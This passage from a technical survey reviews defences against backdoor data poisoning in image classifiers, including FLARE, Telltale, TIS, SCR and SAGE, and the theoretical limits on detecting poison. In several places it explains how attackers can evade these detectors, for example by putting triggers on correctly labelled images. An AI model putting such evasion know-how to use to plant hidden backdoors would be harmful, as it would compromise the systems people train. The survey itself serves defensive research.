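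Hou and colleagues trained models with all-to-one, all-to-all and untargeted backdoors, using BadNets and WaNet triggers. The all-to-one backdoors soon worked almost every time. Over the first ten epochs, the success rates of the all-to-all and untargeted backdoors stayed below the model's clean accuracy, and the untargeted rates stayed near zero. Brightening images poisoned with these two kinds lowered the model's confidence about as much as brightening clean ones.

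An attacker who wants a model to read stop signs as speed-limit signs has little reason to use either design. All-to-all backdoors also usually worked less often once training had finished. But a defender can't rule out either design, and an untargeted backdoor would suit an attacker who only wants the model to fail.

### FLARE: unusual activations in every layer

Hou and colleagues found that the layers in which poisoned images separated from clean ones depended on the attack. Under all-to-all BadNets, for example, the two groups were distinct in the early and middle layers but mixed in the deep ones. FLARE therefore collects evidence from the whole network.

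Each layer of an image classifier produces many feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where the layer responds to some pattern. FLARE uses them as follows:

1. Train a model on all the data, poison included.
2. For each feature map, use the mean and variance that the model recorded during training to measure how typical each value is. Keep only the least typical value, whether it is unusually high or unusually low.
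3. Join these values from all the layers into one long description of the image, then compress it.
4. Cluster the descriptions. If the clean images break up into several tight groups, leave out the last layer and try again.
5. Once most images hold together, split the dataset into two clusters and flag the more stable one as poisoned.

Step 4 is necessary because the last layers separate cats from dogs well, so clean images of each class can form their own tight cluster. Without this step, FLARE wrongly flagged 20% of the clean images in one test.

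Stability measures how much the required density can rise after a cluster forms before the cluster breaks up, where density is 1 divided by the distance between neighbouring images. For example, if the two clusters separate at a distance of 10 (density 0.1), the clean cluster might break up at a distance of 5 (density 0.2) and the poisoned one at a distance of 2 (density 0.5). Their stabilities are then 0.1 and 0.4, so FLARE flags the poisoned cluster as the more stable one. Hou and colleagues expect this result because the poisoned images share a trigger.

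The tests covered 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the dataset poisoned. The table gives the lowest and highest share of poisoned images that each method found. Activation clustering is an older method that splits each class in two using only the last hidden layer.

| Method | All-to-one (8 attacks) | All-to-all (7 attacks) | Untargeted (7 attacks) | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
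| Activation clustering | 0% to 99.9% | 0% to 0.04% | 0% to 0.7% | 0% to 10% |
| Scaled prediction consistency, simple version | 26% to 100% | 4% to 33% | 6% to 16% | 14% to 32% |
| MSPC | 55% to 100% | 11% to 15% | 8% to 16% | 9% to 19% |
| FLARE | 98% to 100% | 96% to 100% | 81% to 100% | 0% to 0.3% |

Against all-to-all BadNets, MSPC flagged 11.7% of the poisoned images and 16.8% of the clean ones, so removing the flagged images raised the poison share of the data from 10% to 10.5%. MSPC found only 55% of the images poisoned by all-to-one WaNet, compared with 88% in Pal and colleagues' own test.

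FLARE's worst result was 80.5%, for untargeted WaNet. It missed about 970 poisoned images, which made up 2.1% of the data it kept (a normalised corruption ratio of 21%). A model retrained on this data misclassified triggered images only 1.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% without a defence. The filtered data was therefore safe to train on, at least against this attack, but it contained far too many poisoned images to use as a base set.

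FLARE rarely flagged clean images as poisoned, but its error rate was not always negligible. It flagged 0.01% of the images in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and 2.9% in an unpoisoned Tiny-ImageNet. With a different network, VGG-19, it flagged 9.9% of the clean images under the untargeted BadNets attack.

The stability threshold in step 4 can also be set too high. Values from 0.01 to 0.03 worked on all five attacks that Hou and colleagues tried, but at 0.04 FLARE flagged 34% of the clean images under Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. At 0.05, it also flagged 41% of the clean images under all-to-all BadNets. A defender who saw FLARE remove a third of a dataset would probably suspect a bad setting but couldn't rule out heavy poisoning.

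### Telltale: the rhythm of the loss

In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), Gao, Peng and colleagues show that poisoned images don't always have a low loss. Under the Narcissus attack, poisoned images had a higher loss than clean ones throughout training. The same often happened with partial backdoors, which work only on images from one class. To make one, the attacker also adds cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels.

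Their method, Telltale, ignores whether the loss is high or low and looks at how it changes. It records every example's loss after each epoch of ordinary training, then takes four steps:

1. **Truncation.** Discard the epochs before the model's validation loss levels off.
2. **Compression.** Use a small neural network to reduce each remaining series to fewer numbers, which removes some of the noise.
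3. **Fourier transform.** Break each compressed series into regular oscillations, and record the size (amplitude) and timing (phase) of each one.
4. **Clustering.** Group the results with an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself, and remove the poisoned examples as outliers.

One image might have losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 over four epochs, and another 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3. Their averages are the same, so a threshold on average loss can't separate them. Without the compression, the amplitudes are 0.8, 0, 0, 0 for the first image and 0.8, 0, 0.4, 0 for the second, where the 0.4 represents the alternation between epochs.

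Without the Fourier transform, Telltale found only 83% of the poisoned images in one test and flagged 40% of the clean ones. Why the transform helps so much is not obvious, since the transform alone preserves the relative distances between examples. The benefit probably comes from treating amplitude and phase as separate coordinates. The change of scale may also help, because the clustering step uses a fixed radius. If scale matters, the radius may need adjusting for other datasets, although Gao and colleagues used the same value throughout.

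| Data and attack | Poison rate (whole dataset) | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 5% | 97.3% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| CIFAR-10, partial backdoor | 1% | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| ImageNet with 1,000 classes, partial backdoor | 1% | 98.7% | 0.75% |
| Film reviews, misspelled trigger word | 3% | 99.4% | 0.17% |
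| Spoken digits, noise trigger | 1% | 94.7% | 0.27% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0% | n/a | 1.24% |

At a poison rate of 0.05%, CIFAR-10 contains 25 Narcissus images, and Telltale found 24 of them while discarding about 300 clean ones. Against the WaNet attack, it missed 67 of 2,500 poisoned images, which made up 0.14% of the data it kept. Gao and colleagues checked these 67 and found that the backdoored model didn't assign 40 of them to the attacker's class, so those 40 hadn't trained the model to respond to the trigger they carried.

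Telltale's tests cover an unusual range of data for this field. The method needs only a loss, so it also works when a model predicts a number instead of a class. In a test on estimating people's ages from photographs, it found all the poisoned images and flagged 0.04% of the clean ones.

The abstract gives a minimum detection rate of 95.52% and a maximum false-positive rate of 0.61%, but the paper's lowest detection rate was 94.65%, for spoken digits, and Telltale wrongly flagged 1.24% of the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 (about 620 images) and 1.97% of the clean images under Adaptive Blend. These are still good results, but if the CIFAR-10 figure is typical, a defender who cleans many datasets, most of them harmless, would lose about one example in 80 each time. The paper doesn't test all-to-all or untargeted backdoors.

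### Topological Invariance Sifting: neighbours that stay the same

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, study defenders who lack the resources to train a whole network. They download an encoder, a network that someone else has trained to turn images into features, and train only a few layers on top of it. The attacker may have poisoned the dataset, the encoder, or both.

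Many earlier methods do badly here because the encoder's features hardly change during training. On GTSRB with a clean encoder, ABL isolated the 392 images that the model seemed to learn fastest, and none was poisoned under either BadNets or Blend. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of one class poisoned by BadNets, spectral signatures found half of the poisoned images but also flagged 37% of the clean ones.

Instead of looking for poison, Topological Invariance Sifting (TIS) selects the 1% of each class that looks most credible. It first trains the new layers on the whole dataset and records each image's features in several layers. It then applies two rules within each class:

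- **Majority rule.** Cluster the images in each layer, and keep only those that belong to the largest cluster in every layer.
- **Consistency rule.** For each remaining image, find its nearest neighbours in each layer. Count the neighbours that appear in every layer and have the same label as the image, and select the images with the highest counts.

Suppose a picture of a dog has neighbours A, B, C and D in one layer, A, B, C and E in the next, and A, B, C and F in the last. If A, B and C all have the label "dog", the picture's score is 3. A backdoored picture of a cat labelled "dog" might lie among cats in the early layers and among dogs in the last one, so no neighbour would appear in every layer and its score would be 0.

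Zhang and colleagues tested TIS on five image datasets with nine attacks each, poisoning 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the target class. The selected images were all clean in 212 of the 225 cases. Some cases were easy because TIS selected so few images. STL-10 has only 500 training images per class, so TIS picks about five, and when 10% of the class is poisoned, five random images would all be clean 59% of the time. On CIFAR-10, TIS picks at least 50 images from the class, too many for luck to explain a clean result.

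Most of the failures were on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that often include neighbouring digits. Under SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern to images, the subset selected from SVHN contained six poisoned images at a 20% class poison rate.

Zhang and colleagues also used Meta-Sift, which ranks images by their loss, to select 1% of the same data. They report that it failed against simple attacks such as BadNets, Blend and SIG. It did especially badly on SVHN when the encoder contained the same backdoor as the dataset. Meta-Sift did far better in Zeng and colleagues' own tests, probably because they trained the whole network. The comparison therefore supports using TIS when the encoder is fixed, but doesn't show that TIS would beat Meta-Sift in ordinary training.

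### From a clean 1% to a clean model

Zhang and colleagues use the selected images as a seed to train a clean model, in a procedure called T-Core. They first enlarge the seed with confusion training, which comes from an earlier poison detector. A model trains on the untrusted images with their given labels and on the trusted images with random wrong labels, minimising

λ × (loss on untrusted images) + (1 − λ) × (loss on trusted images with wrong labels),

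where λ sets the balance between the two.

The wrong labels stop the model from connecting ordinary features with the right classes but leave the link between trigger and class intact, so clean images tend to have a high loss. Because the encoder is fixed, many clean images keep a low loss too, so a low loss doesn't prove that an image is poisoned. But the images with the highest losses were all clean in Zhang and colleagues' tests. T-Core adds these images to the trusted set and repeats the process.

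When the trusted set reached 20% of the dataset, it contained at most 0.35% poison across five datasets and seven attacks. When it reached half the dataset, 82 of its 2,500 images (3.3%) were poisoned under BadNets on STL-10. The full dataset was only 2.5% poison, so a random half would have been cleaner. Zhang and colleagues report this count themselves, but it contradicts their claim that contamination stays below 1% at that size.

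T-Core stops at 20% and then works on the encoder. It lowers the model's accuracy by changing a few scaling parameters, then finds which of the encoder's internal channels do most to restore accuracy on the trusted images. It keeps about 90% of the channels and retrains the rest from scratch.

Finally, it trains on the trusted images and gradually adds more. At first it adds images with a low loss, which the partly trained model already classifies well. Later it trains a temporary copy of the model on the remaining untrusted images and adds those whose loss falls the least. This stage relies on backdoored images being easy to learn, the assumption that Hou and colleagues criticise, but most of the clean data is already in the trusted set by then.

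T-Core's success depends heavily on when it stops. Under Blend on CIFAR-10, stopping at 90% of the dataset let in 13 poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 5.9% of the time. Stopping at 95% let in 88 poisoned images, and the attack's success rate rose to 79%. The defender can't see these counts, and a 90% cut-off would be too high if more than a tenth of the data were poisoned.

With the 90% cut-off, T-Core kept attack success rates below 10% whether the attacker had poisoned the dataset, the encoder, or both with the same trigger. Clean accuracy often rose, because T-Core retrains part of the encoder, a step the undefended model doesn't go through. But it fell on the small STL-10 dataset, in one case from 76.6% to 55.2%.

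### What the poisoned examples must have in common

All four methods assume that poisoned examples differ as a group from clean ones in something the method measures. Scaled prediction consistency assumes that the trigger controls the prediction. FLARE and Telltale make a weaker assumption, that the poisoned examples form a group of their own. TIS assumes that clean images are the majority in each class and keep their neighbours from layer to layer.

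Attackers can weaken these differences by also putting the trigger on correctly labelled images, so that it no longer separates poisoned images from clean ones. WaNet, partial backdoors and Adaptive Blend all do this. FLARE had its worst result against WaNet, and MSPC had one of its worst. On CIFAR-10, T-Core's trusted set also contained the most poison under WaNet when the set reached half the data. An attacker who knows how TIS works can also design a trigger that imitates the features it looks for.

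None of the four papers tests an attack that changes only labels, which may be a more serious gap. FLIP, for example, puts no trigger in the training images, so brightening has no trigger to preserve and there is no reason to expect FLARE to find unusual activations. Telltale might detect a mislabelled cat because its loss behaves oddly late in training, but the loss on a correctly labelled but unusual cat might do the same. TIS seems the most likely to catch these attacks, because its consistency rule counts only neighbours with the same label, and most neighbours of a cat labelled "dog" should be labelled "cat".

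## Using pretrained models or a few verified examples

Most of the methods so far use only the poisoned dataset, so they can easily mistake an unusual clean example for a poisoned one. Some defenders also have outside information, such as a public model, a few hundred clean images, or a handful of images that an expert has checked. These defenders still don't know the attack, and they depend on the outside information being reliable.

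### Checking labels with CLIP

In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use CLIP to check the labels in a poisoned dataset. CLIP is a public model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. It can sort pictures into classes it wasn't specifically trained on by comparing each picture with the class names.

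They score each image by CLIP's loss on its label and by the loss of a suspect model trained on the poisoned data for five epochs. They call both scores entropy, but unlike the entropy in ABCS, these depend on the label. An image goes into the clean part if its CLIP loss is outside the highest 20% of the dataset and its suspect-model loss is outside the lowest 20%. It goes into the poisoned part if its CLIP loss is in the highest 10% or its suspect-model loss is in the lowest 10%. The rest go into neither part.

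The ranks below are invented, with 100% as the highest loss in the dataset.

| Image labelled "dog" | Rank of CLIP loss | Rank of suspect-model loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 30% | 45% | Clean part |
| Hairless dog | 88% | 85% | Neither part |
| Cat with a yellow square | 96% | 3% | Poisoned part |
| Cat without a trigger | 97% | 99% | Poisoned part |
| Dog with a clean-label trigger | 40% | 4% | Poisoned part |

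Methods based on early learning tend to keep images like the cat without a trigger. CLIP can detect its wrong label because it never trained on that label.

The paper gives its default thresholds as 10% for the clean part and 20% for the poisoned part in one place, and the reverse in another. Only the reverse, used above, makes sense. With the other version, some images would be in both parts, and the clean part would hold at least 80% of the data, whereas Xu and colleagues put it at about 70%.

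After splitting the data, they fine-tune the suspect model on the clean part and make it unlearn the poisoned part, with CLIP's predictions as a guide. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average success rate of 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%. They poisoned 5% of the data, or used a rate of 50% for clean-label attacks. The table shows the remaining attack success rates when they split the data using one score or both.

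| Attacks | CLIP only | Suspect model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed triggers (BadNets, Blend) | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Dynamic triggers (including WaNet and IAB) | 4.7% | 57.7% | 0.3% |
| Clean-label | 46.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Labels only (FLIP and GCB) | 3.6% | 38.7% | 0.2% |

These figures describe finished models, so they don't show how pure the clean part is. Xu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from tests that gave the clean part to other defences as a base set. I-BAU, which a few poisoned images can ruin, did about as well on average as with a base set known to be clean. Against GCB, however, the attack success rate rose from 12.8% to 86.4%, probably because the clean part in that test still contained some mislabelled images.

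CLIP also has to be reasonably accurate on the dataset's images. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, one version of CLIP was only 13.4% accurate, barely above the 10% expected by chance, and the BPP attack still succeeded every time. With a version that was 38.8% accurate, the attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. A defender can estimate CLIP's accuracy by checking how often it agrees with the dataset's labels, since most of those labels are usually correct.

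CLIP's training data comes from the web, so an attacker could have poisoned it too. Xu and colleagues tested a CLIP with a BadNets backdoor. Even when the backdoor's trigger and target class matched those in the dataset, the defence cut the attack success rate to 0.1%. But BadNets is an easy case, because the suspect model's loss is enough to stop it without CLIP. A dynamic trigger would be a harder test. If CLIP had learned the same backdoor, its loss on the poisoned images would be low, and the defender would have only the suspect model's score, which did badly against dynamic triggers. A backdoor in CLIP would not help FLIP at the splitting stage, because FLIP's training images contain no trigger.

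### Confusion training

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced confusion training, which T-Core later used to enlarge its trusted set. The defender takes a model trained on the poisoned data and continues training it on both that data and a small clean set with random wrong labels. The clean set makes up 95% of the loss, and its labels change at every step so that the model can't memorise them.

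This breaks the link between fur and "dog" but not between the yellow square and "dog", so the defender flags images whose labels the model still predicts correctly.

Qi and colleagues train for six rounds, using the images with the lowest loss in each new round, so the poison becomes more concentrated. They also use a statistical test to find classes that seem to contain two distinct groups of images, and flag images only in those classes.

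With 2,000 clean images, the method found 96% to 100% of the poisoned images in 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 3.5% of the clean ones. Most of these attacks poisoned only 0.3% of the dataset, or 150 images. With 250 clean images, it found 84% to 100% but wrongly flagged 2% to 21%. The main effect of a smaller clean set is therefore that more good images are removed. Models trained on the remaining images still reached a clean accuracy of more than 91%, compared with about 94% without a defence.

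On the full ImageNet, the method found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images in each of three attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. On a malware dataset of 600,000 records, it found at least 99.8% of the poisoned records. It found only 86.6% of the poison in an all-to-all backdoor attack, because the model has to recognise the animal in the image as well as the trigger. It would probably miss random label errors altogether, since they have no trigger for the model to keep fitting.

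*SCR* reports much worse results for confusion training with 30 clean images per class. On CIFAR-10, the method found 80% of the poisoned images on average, but none under the BPP and Adaptive Blend attacks. Qi and colleagues found 93% of the Adaptive Blend images with only 250 clean images, so the small clean set can't fully explain the failures. In both failures, the method still flagged some clean images, so its test for suspicious classes may have picked the wrong classes.

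The clean set doesn't need correct labels, so a mislabelled cat in it should do little harm. A cat with a yellow square is more harmful, because the model would train on the square with random labels, at 19 times the weight of the poisoned dataset, and could lose the link that the method relies on. Poisoned images would then look clean. Qi and colleagues took their clean images from unpoisoned test data, so their results don't show how many triggered images would cause this. They suggest Meta-Sift as a possible source of a clean set.

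### SCR: subtracting what clean examples explain

SCR also needs labelled clean images, but it compares features instead of retraining the model to forget them. For each image, it finds the mixture of clean images from the same class that comes closest to the image's features. If *h* is the image's features and *r*ⱼ are those of the clean references, SCR chooses weights *a*ⱼ that minimise

‖*h* − Σ *a*ⱼ*r*ⱼ‖² + λ Σ *a*ⱼ².

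The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and λ discourages the method from relying on just one or two references. Subtracting the mixture from *h* gives the residual, the part of the image that the mixture of clean references doesn't reproduce.

Suppose there are two features, and two clean pictures of dogs are at (0, 0) and (4, 0). Ignoring λ, the mixtures are the points on the line between them.

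| Image labelled "dog" | Features | Closest mixture | Residual | Residual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Hairless dog | (7, 0) | (4, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| First poisoned cat | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Second poisoned cat | (2, 3) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 |

The hairless dog's residual is as long as those of the poisoned cats, but it points in a different direction. SCR identifies a shift that many residuals in a class share, in this case upwards, and scores each image by how far its residual extends in that direction. The hairless dog scores 0 and the poisoned cats score 3. When the researchers scored images by residual length instead, SCR found only 70% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

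Clean classes can have shared shifts too, so SCR examines individual images only in classes whose shift is far stronger than that of the median class. Without this step, it wrongly flagged 47% to 63% of clean images. To set the cut-off for flagging an image, SCR leaves out each clean reference in turn and measures its residual against the others.

SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned images in every test, across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On average, it wrongly flagged 2.0%, 0.4% and 0.2% of the clean images on the three datasets, and it removed nothing from their unpoisoned versions. The tests used 30 reference images per class, which is only 300 images on CIFAR-10 but 6,000 on Tiny-ImageNet, or 6% of its training set.

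Clean images alone don't explain this success. Six other methods had the same number of clean images per class, and on CIFAR-10 they all found less of the poison than SPECTRE, which had no clean images. SPECTRE found 86% on average, but the researchers had told it the target class and the number of poisoned images. FLARE, which had neither clean images nor this information, found only 41%. It did far better in Hou and colleagues' tests, perhaps partly because they poisoned 10% of the dataset, while most of the attacks here poisoned 1% or 5%.

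SCR assumes that the attacker targets one class. An all-to-all backdoor could shift every class by a similar amount, so none would stand out. *SCR* leaves attacks with several targets to future work.

A poisoned reference would undermine SCR by shrinking the residuals of other poisoned images and raising the cut-off. In the example above, suppose a third reference labelled "dog" is really a poisoned cat at (1, 3). The first poisoned cat's residual then falls to zero, and the second's falls to (0.5, 0.5). The cut-off would rise because the bad reference has a large residual when SCR leaves it out. With 30 references and many more features, one bad image might matter less, but the main experiments don't test this.

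### SAGE: comparing each image with known poison

Han and colleagues point out that anyone who checks images carefully enough to find clean ones may also find some poisoned ones. Their method, SAGE, uses both. Its default set for CIFAR-10 has 22 training images: 20 clean ones, two from each class, and two poisoned ones.

That is too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares images using a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100. During that training, the extractor had to predict the class of each image from its similarity to a few labelled images. SAGE applies the same rule to the poisoned dataset, with "poisoned" and "clean" in place of the classes. An image's score is

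Σ *g*ⱼ exp(τ*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(τ*s*ⱼ),

where *s*ⱼ is the cosine similarity between its features and those of verified example *j*, and *g*ⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The scale τ sets how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5.

Here is the calculation for one candidate and four verified examples, with invented similarities.

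| Verified example | Similarity to candidate | Weight if τ = 13 | Weight if τ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.8 | 32,860 | 16.4 |
| Clean | 0.6 | 2,441 | 8.2 |
| Clean | 0.6 | 2,441 | 8.2 |
| Clean | 0.2 | 13 | 2.0 |
| **Candidate's score** | | **0.87** | **0.47** |

SAGE would remove the candidate if τ were 13 and keep it if τ were 3.5. The paper reports a learned τ of about 13 in one appendix and about 3.5 in another, apparently for the same settings, so anyone rebuilding SAGE would need to check which value the detector uses. The value of τ matters even more with 20 clean examples and two poisoned ones. If the examples within each group are equally similar to the candidate, SAGE removes it only when the poisoned ones are more similar than the clean ones by 0.18 if τ is 13, or by 0.66 if τ is 3.5.

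Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on triggerless attacks, which make a model misclassify one chosen image. They used feature collision, gradient matching and bullseye polytope, which surrounds the target with poisoned images in feature space. They ran each attack with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, under three limits on how much the attacker could change a pixel.

On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in all nine settings. This left at most about 20, which is 0.04% of the data and a normalised corruption ratio of 4%. The attacks then succeeded in no more than one of 20 trials. SAGE removed 769 to 995 images in total, or 1.5% to 2.0% of the dataset, and 35% to 51% of them were clean.

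In the gradient-matching tests, clean accuracy fell from about 95% to 90% with SAGE, even though it removed less than 2% of the data. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with deep *k*-NN, which removed only about 200 images in the same tests. The drop is therefore more likely due to a difference in how the researchers trained the models than to the loss of data.

SAGE found a smaller share of the poisoned images on Tiny-ImageNet (126 of 250), but the attack success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

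Its results against backdoors were weaker too. Han and colleagues tested Narcissus and three versions of Wicked Oddities, an attack that picks the images where poison will have the most effect. Each attack poisoned 10% of one class. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Confusion training | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 9.9% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
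| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 80.7% | 89.6% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 56.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 7.2% |

FLARE's models had clean accuracy of 46% to 55%, compared with 93% to 95% for SAGE. SAGE offers the best compromise on the three Wicked attacks, but the backdoor still works between a quarter and half of the time, which is a serious problem.

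### Getting the verified examples right

If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, an inspector who never makes mistakes would have to check about 200 images on average to find two poisoned ones. Ordinary annotators would be little help with clean-label attacks. At the error rates Zeng and colleagues measured, fewer than 2% of the images that annotators flagged in this dataset would be poisoned. Han and colleagues therefore assume that the inspector is a forensic expert.

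The expert should also check clean images from every class. With clean examples spread evenly across the classes, SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen at random. (The paper's main results imply 350 to 500 wrong removals for the same attacks with an even spread, but that is still far fewer.)

If the expert passes a poisoned image as clean, SAGE treats it as evidence that similar images are clean. Suppose an undetected poisoned image with a similarity of 0.8 replaces one of the clean images with a similarity of 0.6 in the worked example. With τ at 13, the candidate's score falls from 0.87 to 0.48, and SAGE keeps the candidate. Two correctly identified poisoned images would usually outweigh one such mistake, but not two such mistakes. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the effect of these mistakes. They also haven't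 tested SAGE with a poisoned feature extractor, which could make poisoned images look similar to clean ones.

### The comparison with Meta-Sift

Han and colleagues ran several filters on the same nine triggerless settings. The table gives each filter's range of averages. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 15% to 100% of the time.

| Method | Poisoned images found (of 500) | Images removed | Share of removals that were wrong | Attack success rate |
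|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 480–500 | 769–995 | 35%–51% | 0%–5% |
| Deep *k*-NN | 19–219 | 205–406 | 46%–91% | 0%–20% |
| EPIC | 57–481 | 9,190–20,174 | 95%–99.7% | 0%–15% |
| Meta-Sift | 24–105 | 1,000 | 89%–98% | 15%–60% |

When Han and colleagues deleted the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift ranked lowest, they removed at most 21% of the poison. But Meta-Sift's designers built it only to pick the safest images. It can do that even with hundreds of poisoned images in the middle of its ranking, because a defender who needs a base set doesn't use those images.

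Even so, the bottom of the ranking contained more poisoned images than expected by chance. A thousand images deleted at random would include about ten poisoned ones, so Meta-Sift did roughly two to ten times better. But on Tiny-ImageNet, it found an average of 3.3 of the 250 poisoned images, compared with 2.5 for random deletion.

SAGE also had an advantage in this comparison because it started with two known examples of the poison, while Meta-Sift started with none. The results are good evidence against using Meta-Sift's lowest ranks as a filter, but they don't test it as a sifter, because Han and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,000 images it ranked highest were poisoned.

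## What can be proved about recovering clean data

Almost all the evidence so far comes from experiments, which cover only the attacks that someone thought to run, whereas a proof can cover every attack within stated limits. A proof might guarantee the purity of the selected subset, the method's retention, or only that the final model has low loss. A defender who wants a base set needs a purity guarantee, which is rare.

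### Why the data alone cannot settle the question

Suppose a dataset contains ten pictures of an unfamiliar traffic sign, five labelled "stop" and five labelled "yield". Either the sign means "stop" and an attacker relabelled five pictures as "yield", or it means "yield" and the attacker relabelled the other five as "stop". The dataset is the same in both cases, so a method that sees only the dataset selects the same pictures in both. The pictures that are clean in one case are poisoned in the other, so if 80% of the selected pictures are clean in the first case, only 20% are clean in the second. No method can therefore guarantee that more than half of the pictures it selects are clean, and a random draw already achieves half on average.

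Many proofs, like Meta-Sift's objective, therefore assume that most of the data is clean. If seven of the ten pictures have the label "stop" and the attacker changed fewer than half of the labels, "stop" must be the correct label. But this works only because all ten pictures show the same sign, so their correct labels must be the same.

Even when a large majority of the data is clean, every useful purity guarantee has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images are poisoned and the defender knows nothing about what clean images look like. Any ten images could be the poisoned ones. Averaged over all these possibilities, the subset that a method selects is 1% poison, so in at least one of them it is 1% poison or more. The method therefore can't guarantee a normalised corruption ratio below 100%.

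Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show that this problem also arises with real pictures. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels alone. Models trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when a hat was added. A cat in a hat is plausible, so a defender can't tell from the picture whether an attacker made it. Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball, and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to classify a picture as a deer.

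### How much data universal detection would need

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, study the simpler task of deciding whether a dataset has been poisoned at all. They give the detector the training data and the exact probability distribution of clean examples, which no real defender knows. They prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than random guessing.

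When the number of possible examples is finite but large, the detector needs a training set of at least roughly

√(β|*X*| ln(1/2α)),

where |*X*| is the number of possible examples, α is the error rate the defender will accept, and β is how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. The square root is the one from the birthday problem. Suppose clean images are spread evenly over all possible images, while a completely poisoned dataset comes from a random thousandth of them. If the detector doesn't know which thousandth, the two datasets look alike until the same image starts to turn up twice.

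With α at 10% and β at 0.1%, the bound is about 10 examples for Iris (a small table of flower measurements), about a billion for Adult (a table of census records), and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small enough, but there are far too many possible images for that result to apply to them.

This rules out a detector that works against every attack, but Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in particular settings. The theorem also counts any sufficiently different distribution as an attack, even if it wouldn't plant a working backdoor, so a defender who worries only about effective attacks has an easier problem. The result doesn't apply directly to sifting, because a sifter doesn't have to decide whether poison is present, although a corollary extends the result to judging single examples.

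Defenders who rely on a downloaded model may also be unable to tell whether it contains a backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for a large class of networks, whoever trains the model can plant backdoors that are statistically undetectable even to someone who can read every weight.

### Incompatibility clustering

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, assume that training on poisoned data doesn't help a model with clean data, or vice versa. To make this precise, they call a set *T* incompatible with a set *S* if a model trained on a random fraction of both together has an average error on *S* at least as high as one trained on a random fraction of *S* alone.

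The first theorem concerns sets for which a model trained on a random fraction of the set has the lowest possible error on the whole set. If every group of poisoned examples is incompatible with every group of clean ones, and vice versa, the smallest such set is either all clean or all poisoned.

The proof compares a mixed set with its clean and poisoned parts. Suppose a set has six clean and four poisoned images, and a model trained on a random half of them misclassifies, on average, 20% of the clean images and 30% of the poisoned ones. Its error on the whole set is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24%. Removing the poisoned images can't raise the error on the clean ones, so the six clean images alone have an error of at most 20%, and the mixed set is not the best. The same holds for any mixed set, because at least one of its two parts has an error no higher than the average and is smaller than the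 whole set.

A defender can remove the best set, search what is left, and repeat until every example belongs to a group that is all clean or all poisoned. To decide which groups are clean, Jin and colleagues train one model on each group and hold a vote. A group votes for another if its model correctly classifies more than half of the other group's examples. A group is treated as clean if the groups that vote for it together contain more than half of the data.

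For the vote to work, the data must have what Jin and colleagues call the compatibility property:

*R*(*C*′ → *C*″) < 1/2 ≤ *R*(*C*′ → *P*′).

Here *R*(*A* → *B*) is the error on *B* of a model trained on *A*, *C*′ and *C*″ are any two separate sets of clean examples, and *P*′ is any set of poisoned examples. The property means that a model trained on clean data gets more than half of any other clean set right, and no more than half of any poisoned set. Their Theorem 3.4 states that the vote identifies every group correctly if this property holds and every group is all clean or all poisoned.

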